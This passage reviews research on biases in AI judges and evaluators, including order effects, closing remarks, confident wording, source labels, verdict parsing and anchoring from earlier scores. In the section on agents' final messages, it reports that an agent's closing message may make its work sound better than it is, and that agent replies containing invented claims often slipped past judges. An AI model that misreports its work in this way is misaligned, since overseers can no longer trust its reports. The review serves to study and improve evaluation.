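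Igoe and colleagues' test did not include the conflicting findings that make a mixed report difficult. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, first had models answer contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and then gave them documents on both sides. All the models were more likely to keep their original answer when the document supporting it came first. The effect was again modest, at 3.5% for Llama 3.1 70B.

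Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, found larger order effects, but their direction varied by model. They tested 12 models on questions with one correct source and one false source. One source was a passage of text and the other a list of structured facts, such as one linking a film to the city where it was shot. When the structured facts were false, putting the correct passage first raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy score by 19.7 points but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's by 7.7. Seven of the 12 models did better with the correct source last.

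Swapping the sources in this experiment also changes which format comes first, so a preference for one format coming first could look like an order effect. Such a preference can't explain the results for every model. DeepSeek V3.2 also did better with the correct source last when the text was false and the facts were right, and Open-Mistral 7B did better with the correct source first in both cases. The reasoning models generally had smaller gaps.

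*Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) reports equally mixed results from swapping the order of a correct and a conflicting text. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the effect ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points.

The size of an order effect can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt, even when its direction is consistent, so an effect measured with one prompt may be a poor estimate for another. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured primacy in Google's Gemma 4 under ten conditions that varied the heading, the wording and the number of cues. The model favoured earlier material in all ten, but the effect was about five times as large in one condition as in another. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), reordering the text changed the answers of two models by 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points. A sham treatment, used as a placebo for the changes under test,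 reduced these effects to 16.0 and 11.7 points.

For the report with five findings, this evidence suggests that moving the serious fault from the bottom of the list to the top could change the verdict, but it doesn't show which way. A judge that gives much more weight to what it reads first would become harsher, and one that gives much more weight to what it reads last would become more lenient. The size of the change is also uncertain, because none of these experiments put one serious fault among several favourable findings and asked for an overall verdict.

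### Why position matters

One proposed explanation involves attention, the step in which a model draws information from other tokens. In most chat models, a restriction called causal masking lets each token draw only on earlier ones, so more tokens can use the start of a prompt than the end. When a model compares two answers, it therefore processes the second with the first available, but processes the first without any information about the second.

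Models also tend to develop attention sinks, tokens at the very start of a text that receive a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. These sinks could give early material an extra advantage.

Another explanation is that models learn to favour the positions that were useful in training. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested both ideas by training small models from scratch on memory tasks. In one task, the model read 64 nouns and had to repeat all of them in any order. In the other, it had to repeat only the last one to seven nouns. Models trained on the first task tended to start from the beginning of the list, a form of primacy, while those trained on the second recalled late items best. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled items at the beginning and end best and those in the middle worst.

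The second task rewards memory for recent items, which explains the recency effect. The primacy effect is more surprising, because the first task rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues therefore repeated the first task with two other network designs. An older type of network that also reads from left to right still started its recall at the beginning of the list. T5, which can draw on words in both directions as it reads the list, was about equally likely to start anywhere. When the researchers disrupted the attention sinks in the trained models, primacy disappeared and recall of the full list got worse, but memory for the last few items was unaffected.

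This is good evidence about cause and effect in small models that recall lists. Applying it to judges assumes that ordinary training text makes similar demands on memory, and that what a model recalls most readily also counts most in its verdict. The experiment tests neither assumption. The models trained on the full list also recalled nearly all of it, so their primacy was mainly a tendency to start recalling from the beginning of the list. A judge could start with the first finding and still give all five equal weight.

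*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) looked for the source of position bias inside 41 actual judges. A model's attention is divided among many components called heads. Disabling the heads most closely linked to position reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. Part of the bias therefore comes from a small, identifiable set of heads. But about half or more of the bias usually remained, and identifying these heads doesn't explain why they favour a particular position.

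The amount of attention a model gives a position doesn't reliably predict how often it chooses the candidate there. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) asked models to choose from lists of candidates, some with 160 entries. As the lists grew, the models chose candidates nearer the beginning, although the correct answers were spread evenly. This happened in models that distributed their attention across the list very differently. Reversing the index numbers suggested that the cause was the order of the candidates rather than a preference for low numbers.

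Causal masking alone can't determine the direction of the bias. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20B both read from left to right but favoured opposite ends of the same rubric. The Qwen3-based models in Igoe and colleagues' study share nearly all of their architecture but ranged from clear primacy to slight recency, depending on their training and on whether they wrote out their reasoning. Left-to-right reading makes the positions unequal, and training and the form of the answer seem to influence which one the judge favours.

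Judges more often favour the first option, but the direction can differ between judges given the same prompt, and a judge's bias on one task poorly predicts its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 overwhelmingly favoured the second of two news summaries, but had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. An evaluator therefore can't correct for order by adding a fixed amount to the score of whatever comes last. The evaluator has to measure the bias with the same judge, prompt and kind of material, and run each order several times, because a single swap isn't enough to distinguish an order effect from noise.

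## Closing remarks, tone and confident wording

A judge might change its verdict when a report ends on a different remark or describes its findings more confidently, even if the findings and their order stay the same. If a program reads the verdict from the last keyword in the judge's reply, a stray remark after the verdict can also flip the recorded result, even though the judge's decision is the same. An evaluator who sees only a table of verdicts can't tell which of these caused a change.

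### The last word in a debate

The oldest evidence on closing remarks comes from debates, where one side has to speak last. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written debates from debate.org and asked which side had won. To separate the effect of speaking last from the quality of the arguments, they built a set of 1,300 debates in which the side that spoke last had won the audience vote half the time.

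GPT-3.5 picked the side that closed the debate in about 64% of its verdicts. The side arguing for the motion won 389 of 642 verdicts when it closed and 215 of 642 when its opponent did. Changing the labels for the two sides made little difference, and the closing side won between 63% and 67% of verdicts under all four sets. GPT-4 also tended to favour the closing side.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Debatrix*, found a more extreme preference in 22 debates from university championships. In these debates, two teams (the opening half) finish all their speeches before the other two (the closing half) begin. GPT-4 read each full transcript three times at temperature 0 and named the best team. It chose a team from the closing half all 66 times, and the team that spoke last 56 times. The human judges had mostly preferred the opening half, and a perfectly accurate judge would have chosen a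 team from that half about 42 times. GPT-4 named a winning team only 35% of the time.

These results may reflect the content of the debates rather than a preference for whatever comes last. Liang and colleagues suggest that when the arguments are about equally strong, the last speaker may seem more convincing because it can rebut everyone else and nobody can rebut it. A person might respond the same way. In an ordinary sample of debates from debate.org, a rule that always named the closing side matched the audience's choice 67.5% of the time. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a rebuttal makes little sense if it comes before the argument it answers.

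One result suggests that the lack of a rebuttal isn't the full explanation. The Debatrix method has a model analyse one speech at a time and decide from its notes. With GPT-3.5, it chose the opening half 34 times and the closing half 32 times, and was right 52% of the time. The last speaker still went unrebutted, but no longer had a clear advantage. But the model and the procedure both changed, so we can't tell what removed the preference.

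A more recent study found the opposite pattern in people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read a debate between two AI models about who committed the crime in a detective story. Each side made three speeches, and the side that spoke second had the last word. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

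An unanswered final rebuttal was therefore not enough to win. But the study used only four stories and kept the same speaking order within each, so the 63% and the 41% come from different stories. The culprit may have been easier to identify in one pair of stories than in the other.

Debates are also a poor comparison for the end of a report, because a closing speech is a long argument that answers earlier ones, while a report's last sentence may contain no argument.

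### The final message from an agent

An AI agent, which carries out a task in steps by running commands or using other tools, usually closes with a message describing what it has done. This message may make the work sound better than it is. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested whether such messages make judges too lenient, using 2,100 code changes from 21 agents that each worked on the same 100 software issues. Judges saw each change without a message, with the agent's own final message, and with a placebo message that the same agent had written about another issue.

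Adding the agent's message barely affected how often judges accepted code that had failed its tests. Acceptance fell by 1.5 percentage points for a Gemini model and 0.5 for GPT-5 mini, and rose by 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three changes were within the margin of error, and the confidence intervals rule out increases of more than about 1.0, 1.7 and 3.5 points, respectively.

This is good evidence that a closing message has little average effect when the judge can check it against the work. It is weaker evidence about mixed findings, where the work alone doesn't determine the verdict. Individual verdicts may also have changed in opposite directions, leaving an average near zero.

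Many evaluators instead show the judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what such a judge misses. The test used a simulated customer-support desk with a six-step procedure that included looking up the order, checking eligibility and issuing any refund. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs and kept the originals for comparison. Some faults don't show in the reply. For example, an agent that skips the eligibility check can send the customer the same message as one that does the check.

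Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. A judge based on Qwen 2.5 14B, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because it received the same prompt for both, so these rates reflect only its general tendency to flag replies. The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

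The judge's performance depended on its instructions as well as the information it saw. When it saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to, it caught 69% of these faults.

Verdicts based only on the reply were also less stable. Mohammadi repeated the test two months later at temperature 0, with the same model but a newer version of the software that ran it. The judge that checked every step gave the same verdict on 392 of 400 cases, but the reply-only judge did so on 289. The reply-only prompt lacked the information needed to decide most cases, so many of the verdicts were probably close to a tie, where tiny numerical differences can change the outcome.

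One of Mohammadi's faults comes close to testing the effect of a closing sentence. It added an invented statement to the end of an otherwise correct reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The verdict should have changed from pass to fail, but the judge that checked every step flagged only 9 of 50 cases. It caught an apology involving a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 cases. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

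A judge can therefore ignore a closing sentence that should change its verdict. The result also depended almost entirely on which sentence was used. Detection was perfect with the voucher apology and almost absent with the others, so an experiment that tested only one or the other would have been misleading.

### Testing a single closing sentence

Few controlled tests change only a report's final sentence, and neither of these agent studies asked for an overall verdict on mixed findings. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of simulated juries, comes somewhat closer because jurors also have to weigh mixed evidence. It had models judge criminal cases with and without a statement from the defendant. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict 80% of the time, a more lenient one 15% of the time and a harsher one 5% of the time.

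Noise probably caused some of these changes, but it should push verdicts in both directions about equally, so the excess of lenient changes suggests that the statements had a real effect. But one GPT-4o mini juror that acquitted a defendant without the statement convicted after reading it, finding the regret it expressed unsympathetic. Unlike a polite last line in a report, a defendant's statement can contain a defence or show remorse, which may be good reasons to change a verdict.

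A direct experiment would keep the findings of each report fixed, as in the earlier example with three strengths, one middling result and one serious fault, and change only the ending. One version would have no closing remark, and the others would end with a neutral, warm or cold one. Mohammadi's results show why each kind of remark needs several wordings. The same remarks should also be tested at the start. If a warm remark raises the score equally in both places, the cause is its tone, and if it does so only at the end, the cause is its position. Remarks that judge the whole, such as "overall, this is strong work", need a separate condition because they could act as anchors.

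The experimenter also has to check that the remark adds no information about the work. The control condition in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) is a useful model. The study makes exactly one change to the surface form of a scientific sentence and keeps the new version only if a separate check finds that its facts and scope are unchanged.

Recording scores as well as passes would reduce the number of runs needed. In the earlier example of a 0.1-point shift across the cutoff, detecting the effect from passes alone took about 220 runs of each version, whereas comparing scores would take about 140. Spreading those runs over 50 or more reports would also show whether the remark matters only for certain kinds of report.

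### Confident wording

The evidence on tone is much stronger, and most of it comes from AI peer review. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. In one example, a problem "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version and "appears challenging" in the cautious one.

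Six models then reviewed the versions separately and rated them from 1 to 10, with an acceptance threshold of 4.5. The last two columns show the share of papers that a reviewer accepted in one style but rejected in the other.

| Reviewer | Average rating (confident / cautious) | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
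| GLM 4.7 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All six reviewers rated the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect on decisions depended on the cutoff. Gemma 3's average rating changed slightly more than Sonnet 4.6's, but its decisions almost never changed because it rated nearly every paper well above the 4.5 cutoff.

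Confidence didn't cause all of these flips. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also rewrote the papers to resemble native or non-native English, which had no consistent effect on ratings. Sonnet 4.6 still made different decisions about the two versions of 16.0% of papers, and about half of these flips favoured each version. In the confidence test, its decisions differed for 23.8% of papers, and most of the flips favoured the confident version. Gemini 3.5 Flash's decisions differed for 22.0% of papers in the English test and 25.2% in the confidence test, so most of its flips in the confidence test were probably noise. Its ratings also varied much more than Sonnet 4.6's when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly.

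The gap between the last two columns therefore measures the effect of confidence better than the total number of flips does. It is about 18 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 12 for GLM 4.7, and 5 each for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5.

Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for caution. All six reviewers rated the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above the originals. In follow-up tests with three reviewers, adding hedges such as "may" and "appears" to the confident versions also lowered the ratings from all three. Removing boosters, words such as "clearly", had a smaller effect that was significant only for Sonnet 4.6.

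One could object that hedging does change the content, since a claim that a method "may" work is weaker than a claim that it works. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the original papers, so a reader could reasonably infer that the researchers doubted their own results. The cautious versions also scored lower than the confident ones on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the originals (0.895 versus 0.965 out of 1). Removing the hedging and boosting words raised the cautious score to 0.935.

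This objection may explain part of the penalty. But the rewriting was not supposed to change the reported results, and a good reviewer should rely on those results more than on how sure the researchers sound.

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which features of style matter. Two models rewrote 120 papers from the same conference, changing one of six features at a time in opposite directions. Five models then reviewed each version under a standard and a strict prompt. The presentation of evidence mattered most. The share of reviews that gave at least a weak accept was 13 percentage points higher when the rewrite emphasised a paper's reported comparisons than when it played them down. The gap was 12 points for assertive claims of novelty and 9 points for broad claims about where the results apply. Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no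 difference.

The strict prompt told reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation for its own sake. It lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently reduce the influence of style. For the presentation of evidence, the rating gap between the two directions of rewriting grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points. The effect of style also varied by reviewer. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 tended to give lower ratings to papers that GPT-5.5 had rewritten in either direction.

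Li and colleagues also found that papers with low original ratings tended to be rated higher after rewriting, while those with high ratings tended to be rated lower. Noise would produce at least part of this pattern, because a paper that gets an unusually high rating by chance will usually get a lower one the next time, even if nobody rewrites it.

Both studies changed how papers described their own merits, so the results may not carry over to a list of mixed findings. Confident wording could make the strengths in such a list sound stronger, but it could also make the serious fault sound worse, since "the main figure is wrong" is harsher than "the main figure may be wrong". The overall verdict could therefore become more or less favorable.

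### Labels that judges rarely mention

A few words about where a text comes from can also affect a model's choice more than the text's position does. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* compared the two effects in a small version of Gemma 4. The model read two short notes that recommended different terms, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had to choose one of the terms. In the clearest condition, one note was described as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update. Moving a term from the guideline to the update multiplied the odds of the model choosing it by about 8, while moving it from second place to first multiplied them by about 1.7. On the study's logarithmic scale, the source description had about four times the effect of position.

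That ratio comes from 13 pairs of words in one condition, and the framing effect was about half as large when the notes repeated a certain phrase. Preferring a recent update to an older guideline is also often sensible. The experiment shows that framing can outweigh position, but it doesn't show that a judge grading a report would be biased to the same degree.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges compare pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of creative texts. They added an invented date or author description after each answer, regardless of its real source, and then swapped these labels. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when its label said 2025 than when it said 1950. On creative writing, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points.

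Marioriyad and colleagues call this recency bias, as does *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with similar results. Here the term means a preference for a recent date, not for the answer that comes last.

The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels. On creative writing, four of the six judges never mentioned the dates, and the other two mentioned them in 1% and 5% of cases. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Labels attributing the answer to a person or an AI also affected verdicts, and the explanations almost never mentioned them.

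Some of the shift on factual questions may be reasonable, since an answer from 1950 could be out of date, but that defence is much weaker for a short story. The prompt also asked for only a brief reason, so the judge had little room to mention every influence. Still, an evaluator can't rule out the influence of a label by reading the judge's explanation. The same probably applies to a closing remark or a confident tone, so the evaluator needs to compare verdicts on answers with and without that feature.

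### Verdicts read from the last keyword

Judges usually explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, so it makes sense for a program to look for the verdict near the end of the reply. But a program that takes the last matching keyword can record the wrong verdict if the judge adds a remark afterward. Suppose a judge writes, "Verdict: fail. With better sources, this report would pass." The program records a pass. If the judge leaves out the second sentence on another run, the program records a fail. The verdict appears unstable, although the judge failed the report both times.

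A fixed format makes the verdict easier to find. In *SLMJURY*, a study of 16 small judges, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked judges that wrote out their reasoning to finish with the verdict in a special box format. Their software then looked for the verdict using six rules in order of priority.

One keyword can also contain another, as "unsafe" contains "safe". The software in *Context Over Content* (2026) therefore searches the verdict line for "unsafe" first. If it finds no keyword, it looks for common phrases, then for a numerical score, and finally asks a second model, GPT-4o mini, to decide what the reply meant. This procedure produced a verdict for all 18,240 replies, though some of those verdicts may be wrong.

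*PRIMEAPE* takes a stricter approach. Its software rejects missing, ambiguous or conflicting verdicts and never infers one from free text. This loses some data but keeps the failures visible if the evaluator reports how many replies the software rejected.

An evaluator can check for this problem without running the judge again, by applying a last-keyword rule and a stricter rule to the same saved replies. The check is especially important in an experiment on closing remarks, because a friendly last line in a report could prompt the judge to add a comment after its verdict, and the program could wrongly read that comment as the verdict.

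## Earlier scores and verdicts as anchors

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who had seen the wheel stop at 10 typically guessed 25%, while those who had seen it stop at 65 typically guessed 45%. This tendency for estimates to shift towards a number someone has just seen, even when that number is irrelevant, is called anchoring.

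An earlier score or verdict can anchor a language-model judge whenever it is in the judge's context. In a revision loop, an agent reworks a rejected report and the software sends it back to the judge, sometimes with the last score attached. When a judge grades many items in one conversation, the context includes all its previous verdicts. Some systems look up similar past cases and add their verdicts to the prompt. When a judge gives several scores in one reply, it generates each score after the first with the earlier ones in context.

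Earlier material can also cause contrast, in which the verdict shifts away from that material. For example, an average essay looks worse after an excellent one. Like order effects, anchoring and contrast don't show up when the same prompt is rerun.

### A low score from an earlier round

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They used 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the cutoff, under three conditions. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. The 192,000 calls produced 185,271 usable scores.

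Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first, even though the prior score had nothing to do with the text and shouldn't have changed the average.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
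| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The last judge's score change and the last two judges' acceptance changes could easily be due to chance. Gemma's average score moved only a tenth as far as Claude's, but its acceptance rate fell by almost 6 points, presumably because many of its scores were near the cutoff.

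A drop of this size could make a report fail again after all its faults have been fixed, largely because it failed before. In the earlier table of cutoffs, a report with a mean score of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 passed 84% of the time. Lowering its mean by 0.41, the average drop for GPT-4.1, would cut that to about 36%.

It is less clear whether this is anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at GPT-4.1's token probabilities on one creative text that showed a strong effect. Without the extra information, the judge gave a 93% probability to a score starting with 5 and 7% to one starting with 4. With it, the probability of a score starting with 4 rose to almost 100%. The average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the revision notice alone lowered it to 4.80. But a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, whereas with true anchoring,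 a lower prior score should reduce the new score more. The judge may have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong.

On a summary, by contrast, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. An earlier fail may therefore both pull the new score towards the old number and lower it by a general penalty, with the balance between the two effects varying by text. Among the Llama models, only the smallest repeated the pattern from the creative text, and only in part.

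The experiment can't separate these effects because the third condition added an attempt number and changed the prompt's layout as well as adding a prior score. It also had no comparison condition with an irrelevant number. Every prior score was below the cutoff, so we don't know whether a high one would raise the judges' scores. The prompts also didn't indicate that the prior scores were random. In a real revision loop, a low score is some evidence about the previous draft, so a little extra caution might be reasonable.

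Two obvious instructions did not reduce the drop in the summary's score caused by showing the judge a prior score. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.63 when the prompt required it to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring, and by 0.46 when the prompt told it to disregard prior scores and revision information. With that warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered. The warning also raised scores in general. The average with a prior score rose from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the cutoff, and the average without one rose by about the same amount.

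Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted the cases into three categories, and an older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those errors when it saw only the case, but only 25 when the prompt also included the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 cases, the researchers added a wrong label to the prompt themselves. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and 17 of the 167 previously correct verdicts (10.2%) changed to the supplied label.

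The warning worked much better here. Accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label, and the judge changed only 4.3% of its correct verdicts to match that label. Step-by-step analysis showed no clear benefit. The same warning can therefore work when a judge assigns categories even if it fails when the same judge assigns scores, so evaluators have to test it on their own task.

### A history of verdicts on other items

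A judge that grades many items in one conversation also sees earlier verdicts on unrelated items. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether those verdicts affect the current one, using 12 models and about 84,000 calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. Those answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or an even mix.

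The models' most common answer over ten runs was different with a history than without one in 15.3% of combinations of model, item and history. The figure was 29% for code and 6% for meals. Without a history, the models repeated their usual answer about 97% of the time, so noise probably explains only a small part of these differences. Code was the most affected subject here, but code reviews were the least affected texts in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because "ready for production" is a vague standard.

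The direction of the shift is harder to establish. Temkit concludes that the models moved about five percentage points towards the earlier verdicts, but its figures conflict with that conclusion. Its bias score measures how much more often a model gives the answer that dominated the history, or "no" after an even mix. A positive score therefore means a shift towards the history, but the average is −5.4 points.

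The separate figures show where this comes from. After mostly "yes" answers, "yes" became about 5 points more common, as Temkit claims. But "no" became 11 points less common after mostly "no" answers and 10 points less common after an even mix. The examples fit these figures. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano always ruled that the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" was inappropriate. After ten verdicts that were mostly negative, it always accepted the comment.

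Any history of verdicts seems to have made the models more lenient, and a mostly negative history seems to have had a larger effect than a mostly positive one. That would be closer to contrast than to anchoring. The history changed verdicts in either case, and the 15.3% figure doesn't depend on the direction of the change.

The average shift was small compared with how much the shifts varied between combinations, at 0.17 standard deviations. Temkit's software also couldn't read a "yes" or "no" in 7.1% of replies. Counting all of those replies against the effect would shrink it to 0.025 standard deviations, which is almost nothing but still in the same direction. Counting them all in its favour would raise it to 0.32.

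The shift was largest on items where the model was uncertain. It averaged about 4 points on items where a model had given the same answer every time without a history, and 13.5 points on those where its answers had been most divided. An evaluator can't easily guess which items a model will be uncertain about. The model gave the same answer on every run in 79% of cases where Temkit had labelled an item ambiguous.

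Fifty earlier answers produced about the same shift as five. Temkit didn't test fewer than five, so a single answer may be enough. The one exception was in a separate test of token probabilities, where Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" kept rising between 5 and 50 answers.

Temkit also reports that the position of the skewed answers didn't matter, but its evidence for this is weak. Two models read 50 earlier answers about code, of which 45 were evenly mixed and 5 came from a mostly negative set. The shift was 36 points with those five at the start, 39 with them at the end and 38 with them spread out. An evenly mixed history of 50 answers also shifted the two models by 30 and 45 points on the same items, an average of about 38, so the five skewed answers may have added nothing in any position.

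In a better control, Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and the shifts fell from 30 and 45 points to 5 and 18. A long conversation alone therefore explains only part of the effect.

*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) gives similar evidence from marking. Student reports in software engineering received significantly different marks when the model graded them in one continuing chat than when it graded each separately. Separate grading also identified the weak reports more reliably.

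Grading many items in a single prompt saves money but causes the same kind of problem. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models grade the same 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harmful comments and short student answers. For example, Qwen3 4B marked one student's answer as correct when it was alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third. It gave each verdict a probability of at least 85%. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

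Overall accuracy barely changed, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Xie and Alanwar explain the difference with a statistical model of scores and a cutoff. In the model, with the cutoff at the median, a change of batch that accounts for 1% of the variation in the underlying scores flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% flips 14.4%. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions.

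Anchoring explains only part of this, because a new batch also changes an item's position and the texts around it. To separate the causes, Xie and Alanwar edited the prompt partway through a reply. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed between 7% and 23% of decisions, and replacing the other items' texts changed between 9% and 26%.

### When earlier cases push the other way

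The verdict on an earlier case and the content of that case can shift a later verdict in opposite directions. In an early sign of this, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had four models grade how relevant documents were to a search query. The batches ended with the same fairly relevant documents but began with either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the final documents lower scores after the highly relevant ones than after the irrelevant ones. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batches, and in the longest it showed a slight effect in the other direction.

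Those batches contained both the earlier documents and the model's scores for them, so any anchoring to the scores would have offset part of the contrast. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of earlier cases' facts from the effect of their recorded decisions. They wrote 65 refund and claim requests under nine real policies, choosing ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Before deciding each request, the model saw three past cases that were near-copies of it. The researchers separately varied whether the facts of those cases merited approval or denial and whether the recorded decision was "approve", "deny" or missing.

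The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Their facts merit approval | Their facts merit denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 points on average, which is the anchoring effect. When no decisions were shown, changing the facts from ones that merit denial to ones that merit approval lowered approval by 26 points, which is a contrast effect. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 and 21 points. If Yao and colleagues had used only correctly recorded cases, they would have compared 44.1% with 28.7%, found a modest pull of 15 points, and missed the two larger, opposing effects that produced it.

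The contrast may be partly a sensible correction. In one request, a customer had played a game for three hours and wanted a refund under a policy that guarantees one only below two hours. The past cases that merited approval were all below two hours, which draws attention to this customer's longer playtime. But if the contrast were only a correction, it should mainly affect requests that people would deny. Three people judged 40 of the requests, and the effect was about the same on those they approved (25 points) as on those they denied (23 points), though both figures have wide uncertainty.

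The anchoring depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request. When the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points, while the contrast was still 22. The anchoring probably also depends on the request being a close call, since changing the recorded decisions moved approval by 4 points among requests outside the selected group, again with another request's cases.

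A wrong decision in the records can therefore spread to new ones. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored decisions, choosing the cases the system was most likely to retrieve, and this moved new decisions 40 points toward the errors. When a model decided each retrieved case afresh from its facts alone, the shift fell to between 5 and 10 points. But the checking model also made errors, and none of the four versions reached the goal of a 70% reduction on the measure the researchers had planned in advance, with errors placed at random.

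An earlier score or verdict can anchor a judge even when it isn't presented as the judge's own. The prior scores and past decisions in the experiments above weren't, and they still had large effects. Ownership may strengthen the anchor, though. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models answering factual questions tended to stick to an earlier answer they could see if it was their own. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, they changed their minds about as often as when it was hidden (33% and 31%).

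Research on models' internals offers a possible reason why the direction varies so much. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a "yes" or "no" into a model's previous turn and measured how it changed the model's answer to another question about the same thing. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is mainly a hobby. In all 22 open-weight models, the first answer left a similar component in the model's internal state whatever the topic, and removing that single component eliminated at least 83% of the effect.

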